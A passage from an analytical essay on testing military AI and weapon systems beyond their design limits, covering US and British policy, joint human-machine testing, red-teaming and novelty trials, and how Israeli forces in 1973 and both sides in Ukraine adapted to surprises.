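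It is also unclear how well the department follows its current guidance. The 2023 directive requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten AI projects for targeting, surveillance and other military tasks. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the answers don't show that anyone broke the directive. But if nobody monitors a fielded system, changes in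 its false-alarm rate or its rescues will go unnoticed.

### British policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of defending a ship against hypersonic missiles, where the system may have to open fire faster than a human could react.

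The British approach deals more openly with cases where handover is impossible, because it accepts limits set beforehand as a form of human control. The American directive reaches a similar result through its exemption for time-critical defence. The directive is more specific about fallbacks. The British policy requires AI systems to perform reliably within set parameters, and the ministry to review those parameters when it uses a system in a new context, but it seems to have no equivalent of the terminate-or-ask rule. A British designer could satisfy the general principle with any of the six fallbacks, or argue that a particular weapon doesn't need one.

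## Testing beyond the design envelope

Warnings and fallbacks work best if testers have found out before combat roughly where a weapon stops performing well and how badly it then fails. An average score across expected cases reveals very little about either.

### Equal averages, different falls

Suppose a buyer is comparing two air-defence batteries, A and B. Each must handle up to 40 objects at once, and testers record the percentage it identifies correctly.

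| Objects in the raid | Battery A | Battery B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | 97% |
| 30 | 97% | 97% |
| 40 | 95% | 96% |
| 50 | 30% | 90% |
| 60 | 12% | 80% |

Batteries A and B both average 97 per cent correct over raids of 10 to 40 objects. At 50 objects, A gets 35 wrong and B gets five wrong. When its memory fills up, A's computer deletes its whole list of objects and starts again, whereas B's ignores the most distant objects.

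Including larger raids in the average would hardly help if they are rare. If one raid in 50 has 50 objects and the rest are of the expected sizes, A averages 0.98 × 97 + 0.02 × 30 = 95.7 per cent and B averages 96.9, which the buyer might take for a small difference in quality. The drop between 40 and 50 objects, which is 65 points for A and six for B, is much more useful.

Battery B's gentler decline counts as graceful degradation because its designers planned it. Testers have to include the crew to find out whether a battery can also add capacity.

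### The stress-strain model

In a 2008 chapter, Woods and the safety consultant John Wreathall borrowed a curve from materials science for this purpose. A metal bar under tension first stretches in proportion to the load and springs back when the load is removed. A heavier load deforms it permanently, and eventually it breaks. *Fundamental* (2012), a post by the web engineer John Allspaw on the blog Kitchen Soap, quotes the chapter at length.

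Woods and Wreathall plot the demand on an organisation on the vertical axis and how far the organisation stretches in response on the horizontal axis. In the *uniform region*, which corresponds to the competence envelope, existing plans, training and staff cover the demand, and the organisation stretches evenly as demand grows. In the *extra region*, the plans leave gaps, which people fill with extra work, borrowed resources and new methods. If demand keeps growing, they run out of ways to fill the gaps and the system fails, unless they have reorganised in time to handle the higher demand routinely.

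Suppose the battery has four trained people who can each check one suspicious aircraft a minute, and the base can lend it up to 11 others, who are slower and need supervision.

| Suspicious aircraft a minute | People needed to check them all | People added for the last aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 13 | 4 |
| 8 | 18 (only 15 available) | 5 |

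The uniform region ends at four aircraft a minute. The crew can stretch to seven, but each additional aircraft takes more people than the one before.

Testers can therefore measure where the extra region starts, how quickly effort rises inside it and how far it extends before failure. They can also measure *calibration*, or how accurately people judge their own position on the curve. A crew that predicts it will fail at 12 aircraft a minute but fails at eight is badly overconfident.

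The model needs a single scale of demand. That scale is easy to define when demand is the number of aircraft, but a drone that flies like an airliner has no obvious place on it. Unlike a metal bar, a crew can also learn from a test and do better the next time. Kitchen Soap notes that Woods and Wreathall acknowledged limits to the analogy.

The curve also goes out of date because, as the Defense Science Board noted, leaders tend to use up any new margin. Woods and Hollnagel call this the "law of stretched systems". A battery that had plenty of margin when the army bought it may be working in its extra region two years later.

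### Testing people and machines together

Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* applies this approach to people working with automation. Testers give people a series of increasingly difficult cases, including some where the machine performs badly, and plot the joint performance of people and machine against difficulty.

Testing a machine without its users can lead a buyer to choose the worse system. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that a system with a 95 per cent reliable algorithm may do worse than one with a 90 per cent reliable algorithm if its users struggle to correct the errors. For example, if users correct a tenth of the first algorithm's errors, the team gets 95 + 0.5 = 95.5 per cent right. If they correct seven tenths of the second algorithm's errors, the team gets 90 + 7 = 97 per cent right. Users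 can also overrule a machine that is correct, which would lower either figure.

According to Helmer and colleagues, many military designs assume that a person will fix the machine's mistakes, but testers generally don't check this assumption effectively. One reason is that a test with human users may have only tens of participants, while testers can run an algorithm through a huge number of cases. No validated simulation can replace the human participants. If 30 crews face a misleading label and all 30 cope, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

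Morey and Rayo designed joint activity testing to help testers extrapolate from a small number of cases, spread across a range of difficulty, to situations they haven't tested. Extrapolation is risky if performance drops suddenly. A straight line through battery A's scores for 10 to 40 objects predicts 94.5 per cent at 50 objects, but the true figure is 30 per cent. Some of the test cases therefore have to lie past the boundary.

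### Nurses with good and bad predictions

In 2025 Morey, Rayo and Woods published a joint activity test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in *npj Digital Medicine*. Most of their group's earlier tests had 20 to 30 participants. The three researchers describe the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. A good rating was high for patients who had an emergency and low for those who didn't. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

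Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their average ratings for emergency patients and other patients without AI. For example, if those averages were 7 and 3, a loss of 110 per cent would lower an emergency patient's rating by 4.4 points to 2.6, below the average for other patients.

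An overall average could hide this. If the AI were badly misleading in 5 per cent of cases and highly accurate in the rest, the midpoints of the two ranges would give an average gain of 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108, or about 52 per cent, and a hospital that saw only that figure would probably buy the tool.

Some of the worst results came from cases that participants handled easily without AI but on which the algorithm performed poorly. Participants tended to follow the misleading predictions, though a designer might have expected people to correct them. Further analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell which predictions were wrong.

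Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction also helped in some cases and misled in others, but less strongly than predictions did. These results are evidence against the idea that people will notice an AI's mistakes if they are shown an explanation, although the study tested only one kind of explanation.

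### From nurses to weapon crews

The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 also had a clear but wrong machine label. The nurse study suggests that showing the crew more of the underlying data might not have prevented the mistake if the label had stayed just as prominent. Testers could check this in a simulator by showing crews the same aircraft with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, then comparing their decisions.

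The percentages from the nurse study shouldn't be applied to weapon crews. Most participants were students, each worked alone, and no patient's life depended on their ratings. A weapon crew works under a commander and may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Time pressure could make the crew rely more on the label, while training in false alarms could make them more sceptical. Experience alone may not protect them, since according to the researchers neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes.

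An enemy would also try to make misleading cases more common. With the same midpoints, the average gain of 52 per cent becomes a loss of 24 per cent if half the predictions are badly misleading, and the break-even point is when about 36 per cent are. A weapon's AI could pass a fair trial of its average effect and still become a liability once the enemy learned how to make its predictions misleading.

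Most of the evidence for joint activity testing comes from the people who developed it, and their university, Ohio State, now offers the method for licensing. Its licensing page, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, lists tactical decision-making among the uses. An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), calls the developers' work promising but "not yet definitive". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise describes related tests, which deliberately disrupt a team of people and AI, as promising but needing more research to validate them.

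### Red teams, ranges and injected faults

A *red team* plays the enemy and looks for ways to defeat a system. If a red team could fly drones against the original invented battery, it might find that a turn 40 kilometres away fails and one at 25 kilometres works. It could then locate the boundary between the two to within about a kilometre in four steps, each time testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Each step would need several flights, because the outcome near the boundary is partly chance.

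On an *electronic-warfare range*, engineers transmit jamming and spoofing signals at real equipment, as Humphreys's team did with its drone at White Sands. They can increase the interference step by step and record when the navigation fails and what the operator sees. Spoofing tests also require separate instruments to track the weapon's true position, because the weapon's own estimate may look normal. The results apply only to the signals tested, and an enemy may use others.

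*Fault injection* means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Woods reports that some companies running large digital services embrace such small failures even during important periods of operation. A navy could do something similar in an exercise, with the missiles disabled. Testers could secretly hide half of the friendly identification replies, as in the example based on the USS Gettysburg, and time how long the operators take to notice that too many contacts are "unknown".

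Red-teaming of military AI seems to be at an early stage. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has a programme called SABER to build an AI red team that can serve as a model. DARPA says that researchers have usually tested attacks on AI under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, an example of Doyle's catch on the attacker's side. It concludes that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

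SABER doesn't yet seem to have published results that would change this. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for SABER. A red team that attacks only the software would also miss what the nurse study found. DARPA's *EDGE* programme addresses the human side with tools for designing and testing displays that help operators adapt a system in abnormal situations.

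Official guidance calls for realistic tests but leaves much of the method open. Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that a weapon will work against adaptive adversaries but does not specify how far past the design envelope testers must go. The *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 intergovernmental summit in Seoul on military AI commits its supporters to further discussion of measures such as "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols". At the same summit, Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued that testers must retest a system whenever its use or surroundings change, quickly and in the field if necessary.

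### What DARPA's novelty tests found

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which has published more results, set out in 2019 to build AI systems that cope with novelty and to measure how well they do. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme focused on novelty that violates the assumptions in a system's model of the world, which is close to Woods's idea of model surprise. Researchers sorted novelties into three levels of difficulty and eight types, such as new objects, actions, rules and goals.

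*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one AI player performed at the board game Monopoly in trials run by an independent evaluator. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. Partway through each trial, something about the game changed and stayed that way for the remaining games.

The AI player won 76 per cent of games without a novelty and an average of 70 per cent across nine categories of novelty. Its win rate varied widely between categories, from 94 per cent in the best to 29 per cent in the worst. With four players, chance alone would give 25 per cent.

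Detecting a change was also quite separate from coping with it. In one category the AI player scored only 32 per cent for detection but won 82 per cent of its games. In its worst category it scored 48 per cent for detection, twice the best competitor's 24, yet the best competitor won 43 per cent of games. A weapon's test report should therefore give separate figures for detecting changes and coping with them.

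People did well on the same kind of test in a physics game. *NovPhy* (2023) combined eight novelties with five types of physical problem. In most of the 40 combinations, players noticed the change in the first level where it appeared, and they generally scored above 80 per cent after adapting. They did worse where the game required very precise actions. The two games are too different to compare directly, and the Monopoly results long predate the recent gains on ARC-AGI-3.

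*NovGrid* (2022) separates the initial drop in performance from the later recovery. An AI agent learns a task in a simple grid world, and then the rules change. The standard agent's performance dropped sharply at the change. It needed about 300,000 further time steps to adapt and then settled at a lower level than before. Unlike an agent in a simulation, a battery under attack does not have time for that many steps.

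The scoring rules also influence what designers build. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) proposes a score of 1 for an AI agent that understands a novelty and completes its mission, 0.5 for one that detects the novelty and aborts, and 0 for failure. An agent with a 40 per cent chance of success would score higher by aborting, because continuing would score only 0.4 on average. Half credit for aborting may suit a strike on a target that can wait, but it is too high for a battery defending a barracks, where aborting leaves the barracks unprotected.

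### Can a tester plan a surprise?

If testers can describe an event in advance, designers can add it to the weapon's model, and passing the test then shows robustness. But testers cannot test for an event that nobody can describe, so no set of trials can prove that a weapon will handle every surprise.

But an event can surprise some people and not others. The red team knows that its drones will leave the air route at 25 kilometres, while the battery's designers and crew do not. The test surprises them only once, so testers need to keep their scenarios secret and prepare new ones for later tests. If the designers fix the computer and the testers repeat the same flight, a pass shows only that the fix works.

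Testers can also estimate the chance that another attack will reveal a new kind of failure. I. J. Good developed a formula for this from an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of kinds seen only once by the total number of attacks. If a red team makes 200 attacks and finds 30 kinds of failure, 12 of them only once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent. If only two kinds had occurred once, it would be 1 per cent. The formula assumes that later attacks resemble earlier ones, so it probably understates the risk from an enemy with different equipment or ideas.

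### Slope, warning time and recovery

Even a few surprises can show how a weapon and its crew fail. A hypothetical exercise with battery B might produce these results.

| Surprise | Correct identifications at the lowest point | Warning before the first error | Time to return to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raid of 60 objects | 80% | 3 minutes | Never below 80% |
| Half of friendly replies disappear | 55% | None | 12 minutes |
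| Drones fly like airliners | 5% | None | 40 minutes |

The battery handles the large raid fairly well but has almost no defence against the disguised drones at first. Averaging the three lowest scores would give 47 per cent, which is not representative of any of the cases. Measuring the slope requires further tests that vary one factor at a time, such as the point where the drones turn.

Testers need to compare recovery time with the rate of attack. The crew need 40 minutes to work out the trick and have air-traffic control close the route. At two drones a minute, 80 would arrive in that time. The same recovery time might be good enough against one drone an hour.

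Practice with known surprises may or may not prepare people for unknown ones. Woods says that companies which study their small failures develop general skills, even though they expect the next problem to be different. An army could test whether such skills carry over by training ten crews with varied surprises and ten with standard drills for the same number of hours, then giving all 20 a scenario that none had seen. If the first ten recovered no faster, their training probably prepared them only for the surprises they had practised.

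## How armed forces adapt when their machines cannot

Once a weapon reaches its limit, any further capacity has to come from outside it. Crews can use it differently, commanders can send reserves, other units can take over part of the task, and engineers can change the equipment.

Meir Finkel's *On Flexibility* (2011) compares armies that recovered from surprises during the fighting with armies that did not. Finkel commanded Israeli armoured units up to a brigade and later ran the department that develops doctrine for Israel's ground forces. He argues that armies depend too much on predicting the next battlefield and should prepare to recover when the prediction is wrong. Woods cites Finkel's cases as evidence of both resilience and brittleness. Two of the recoveries took place in the October 1973 war, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with Soviet missiles that threatened its tanks and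 aircraft.

### Tanks and the Sagger

In 1967 Israel had successfully used tanks without infantry support against Egyptian infantry. In 1973 the first Egyptian troops to cross the Suez Canal carried the Sagger, an anti-tank missile steered by joystick through a long wire. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse*, it could destroy a tank at 3,000 yards, and its operator, lying in the sand, was almost invisible. Before the war, the Israeli armoured corps had appointed a team to develop tactics against the Sagger, but had not warned the corps as a whole.

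The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) reports that Israel had 293 tanks in Sinai on 6 October and that about half were out of action within 36 hours. On 8 October an armoured battalion charged into an ambush, and nearly all its tanks were destroyed or damaged.

Crews then began assigning one tank in each formation to watch for launches and warn the rest. A Sagger flew at roughly 120 metres a second, so at full range the crews had more than 20 seconds to take cover. They also fired at the launch point, because the operator had to steer the missile until it hit and would probably miss if distracted. Firing at every likely hiding place wasted ammunition. An old method worked best, in which infantry protected the tanks from missile teams and the tanks protected the infantry from other tanks.

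The CIA estimated that these changes made the missile threat manageable within four or five days of the start of the war. When Egyptian armour attacked on 14 October, it reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day. The Israelis adapted without new equipment, since the American anti-tank missiles they had ordered arrived too late. But infantry who had trained to ride with the tanks now had to fight on foot, and they suffered more casualties as a result.

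The Sagger missile was only part of the problem, since enemy tanks destroyed at least three quarters of the Israeli tanks lost in the war. The missiles did so well at first partly because Israel sent tanks forward alone, so Israel recovered largely by giving up that bad tactic.

### Aircraft and the air-defence missiles

The Israeli air force faced several types of missile and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns along the canal. It had no equipment to jam one of the missiles, the SA-6. It still tried for four days to destroy the Egyptian bridges, which the Egyptians had defended heavily because they expected these attacks.

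| Egyptian front | Sorties | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–9 October | 1,897 | 32 | 1.69% |
| 10–24 October | About 6,500 | 19 | 0.29% |

The loss rate fell by more than four fifths, but this overstates the recovery, because on 10 October the air force had stopped trying to hit the bridges. Its pilots also found that they could cope with the defences by flying above 10,000 feet, though their bombing was much less accurate from there. In the terms of the autopilot experiments, the air force had relaxed its goal to preserve its reserve. It couldn't do this on the Syrian front, because Syrian tanks were close to Israeli towns, and its loss rate there over the whole war was three times as high as on the Egyptian front.

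Pilots and engineers found ways to adapt. Doyle's *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF* quotes an account that credits "captains, majors and flight leaders" with designing a new way to attack ground targets. *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, a book review in Israel Defense, reports that pilots reduced the heat that missiles could home in on, and that by the end of the war the air force and Israeli industry had worked out how to defeat the SA-6's guidance.

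The CIA gives more of the credit to the army. Israeli ground forces crossed the canal on the night of 15 October and destroyed many of the missile sites. Aircraft could then support them closely on at least part of the front. The air force had also raided the defended zone, losing 13 aircraft in six days.

| | Tanks | Aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main changes | Lookouts, long-range fire, infantry support | Greater height, different targets, new attack methods |
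| Time to recover | Four or five days | Four days to cut losses, about two weeks to support troops closely |
| Help from others | Infantry | Ground forces that overran missile sites |
| Cost | Heavy early tank losses and extra infantry casualties | About 100 aircraft on both fronts, and less accurate bombing |

The tank crews probably recovered sooner because their solution used people and equipment that the army already had nearby. The air force depended on an army that was itself in trouble for the first few days. Both also drew on American reserves. Doyle reports that the United States flew more than 22,000 tons of weapons and equipment to Israel and also sent replacement jets.

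### Reserves on the Egyptian side

Egypt had planned and rehearsed its canal crossing for years and carried it out very well, but it then had few forces left to respond to anything outside the plan. By 15 October most of its combat troops were east of the canal, and only five widely spaced mechanised brigades, with some artillery and local security troops, defended the west bank. The Israeli force that crossed to that bank began as little more than a tank battalion, but by 24 October it had 15,000 to 20,000 men and about 500 tanks.

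A reserve division on the west bank would have looked wasteful during the crossing, when every unit in Sinai was useful, but a week later it might have stopped the Israelis while they were still few. But the Egyptian high command took several days to grasp the size of the threat, and Egyptian officials later said that field commanders had played it down. A reserve might therefore have arrived too late.

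The CIA criticises Egyptian officers for keeping to plans that had stopped working. This criticism may be partly unfair, because Egypt seems to have wanted a limited success that would restart diplomacy, and digging in near the canal served that aim.

The Israeli crossing also depended on preparation. Years earlier, General Ariel Sharon had marked a section of Israel's own canal wall that his engineers had weakened so that troops could knock it down quickly. He could not know when anyone would need the gap. Despite this preparation, some of the bridging equipment was too large for the roads leading there.

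### What a commander's intent adds

Israeli crews changed their tactics quickly, partly because junior leaders acted on what they saw. But a unit that departs from its orders may ruin someone else's plan. *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise* (Woods and Shattuck, 2000) calls this general situation *distant supervision*, in which a supervisor far away makes the plan and people on the spot face the events that don't fit it.

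Armies try to deal with this through *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. The invented air-defence battery might have orders to check every suspicious airliner by telephone. Its commander could explain that the base must stay open until Thursday and that no civil aircraft may come to harm. If the telephone line fails, the crew can see that asking a neighbouring unit to radio air-traffic control would serve both aims, while firing at unchecked airliners might keep the base open but could harm civil aircraft.

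The plan is still useful when it no longer fits the situation, because the crew can't notice that something else is happening unless they know what should have happened.

Intent works only if subordinates understand it as the commander does. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck, then a US Army lieutenant colonel, reports a study of four active-duty Army combat battalions and calls its findings sobering. Confusion about intent persisted even though the idea had long been in Army doctrine. He concluded that communicating intent depends on "imparting presence", which roughly means that subordinates need to know how their commander thinks well enough to act as if he were there.

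Practice seems to help teams agree on what their commander intends. Researchers tested a scenario exercise with 166 soldiers in 49 Army company teams, and after two hours the teams agreed more closely. This agreement may not last under fire, when each person sees a different part of the battle.

A machine that follows instructions literally also can't use intent. A drone that loses its link has only the targets, limits and fallbacks that its crew loaded. It may follow all these instructions and still defeat the purpose of the mission, for example by destroying a bridge that its own side captured an hour earlier.

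### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have adapted many more times than the armies of 1973 did. Jamming cut the radio links between pilots and drones, so manufacturers added software that flies the final approach. Both armies also use drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, although the fibre limits their range and can snag.

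It is hard to know how long a typical technique stays effective, because publishing the figure would help the enemy. The CSIS study gives one example, in which Zvook's developers need about a week to record a new type of drone before they can retrain their microphone network. An enemy that introduces a new engine therefore probably gains at least a week in which the network cannot identify the drone.

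Soldiers can make some of these changes themselves, but others need engineers. Painting a truck in dazzle stripes takes no engineering, whereas Zvook's developers have to retrain its software. A pilot can often avoid jamming by changing channel or route, but a new radio or guidance module usually has to come from a manufacturer. Soldiers therefore need a quick way to tell engineers what has stopped working, as Israeli Patriot users told them in 1991.

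Lessons also have to reach other units. In 2025 Ukraine opened Brave1, an official online market where units can choose drones and pay partly with points earned for confirmed strikes. Successful equipment can spread as more units order it, though units that compete for points may have less reason to share their methods. Russia's central drone organisation, Rubikon, fights and also trains other units. A central organisation can spread both good and bad methods widely. Neither arrangement helps much if headquarters punishes every departure from procedure, because units will then hide what they have learned.

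The speed of the response matters. Suppose a new control frequency lets 60 per cent of drones reach their targets, but after three weeks the enemy learns to jam it. The rate then drops to 20 per cent until the next frequency is ready.

| Delay before the next frequency | Share of time with a working frequency | Average share of drones that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 60% |
| 1 week | 75% | 50% |
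| 3 weeks | 50% | 40% |
| 9 weeks | 25% | 30% |

Cutting the delay from nine weeks to one raises the average from 30 to 50 per cent, even if the frequencies are no better. A force could remove the delay by keeping a tested frequency unused until it needs one. That frequency is also a reserve, and a unit that is losing drones today will press to use it early.

### What rapid change puts at risk

Local changes can put neighbouring units at cross-purposes. If one battalion moves its drones to a frequency that the next battalion is jamming, it will lose them to its own side, even though each battalion's choice made sense on its own.

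A quick fix can also introduce a new way to fail, as the US Army's change to its Patriot procedures did in 2003. Only about ten days passed between the losses of the British Tornado and the F/A-18. With more time to rehearse the new procedure, the Army might have discovered the danger, but it had an urgent reason to change something.

Testing an update may take up much of the time before the enemy defeats it. To be 95 per cent confident that it causes a dangerous fault in fewer than 1 flight in 100, testers need about 300 flights without such a fault. At 20 flights a day, that takes 15 days. If the enemy will defeat the update three weeks after it is ready for testing, the force can use it for six days. Testers could release it after three days and 60 flights without a dangerous fault, but the fault rate might then be as high as 5 per cent.

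Legal review raises a similar problem. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law, but it doesn't specify how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new. Changing a drone's radio frequency would hardly count, but letting the drone choose its own target after losing its link probably should, and a manufacturer could deliver both changes in the same file.

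### Bounds within which units may adapt

The Israeli tank crews of 1973 raised few of these problems because they changed how they used their tanks and left the guns and ammunition alone. Modern forces could apply the same distinction to software by deciding in advance which changes a unit may make by itself. A possible scheme for an attack drone would be:

| Change | Who may approve it | Check before use |
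| --- | --- | --- |
| Route, or a channel from an agreed list | The crew | Confirm that no neighbour is using or jamming it |
| A stricter confidence threshold | The unit commander | Short test flight |
| A classifier retrained on the same target types | A central engineering team | Tests on old and new images, including civilian vehicles |
| New target types, or attack without a link | Senior officials | Full testing and legal review |

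Rules of this kind can make adaptation faster, because crews don't have to ask permission for every change. Standard procedures had a comparable effect during Israel's hurried mobilisation. According to the CIA, commanders could mix tank crews who had not served together without making them less effective, because everyone had learned the same drills.

Bounds need testing, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten channels and three thresholds make 30 combinations, or 9,000 flights at 300 per combination. If engineers can show that the radio software does not affect target selection, they can test channels and thresholds separately, which takes 13 sets of flights, or 3,900 in total. A weapon built from independent parts is therefore easier to change safely in wartime, but its makers have to design it that way before the war.

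The bounds are set in advance, so they may not fit what happens. An enemy may jam every channel on the list, or start moving missiles in vehicles that the classifier treats as civilian. A unit then needs someone with the authority to widen the bounds within hours. An emergency approval could expire after two weeks unless testers and lawyers had examined the change. Commanders under attack would press to renew it, so the people who decide on renewal should not be the ones who asked for the approval.
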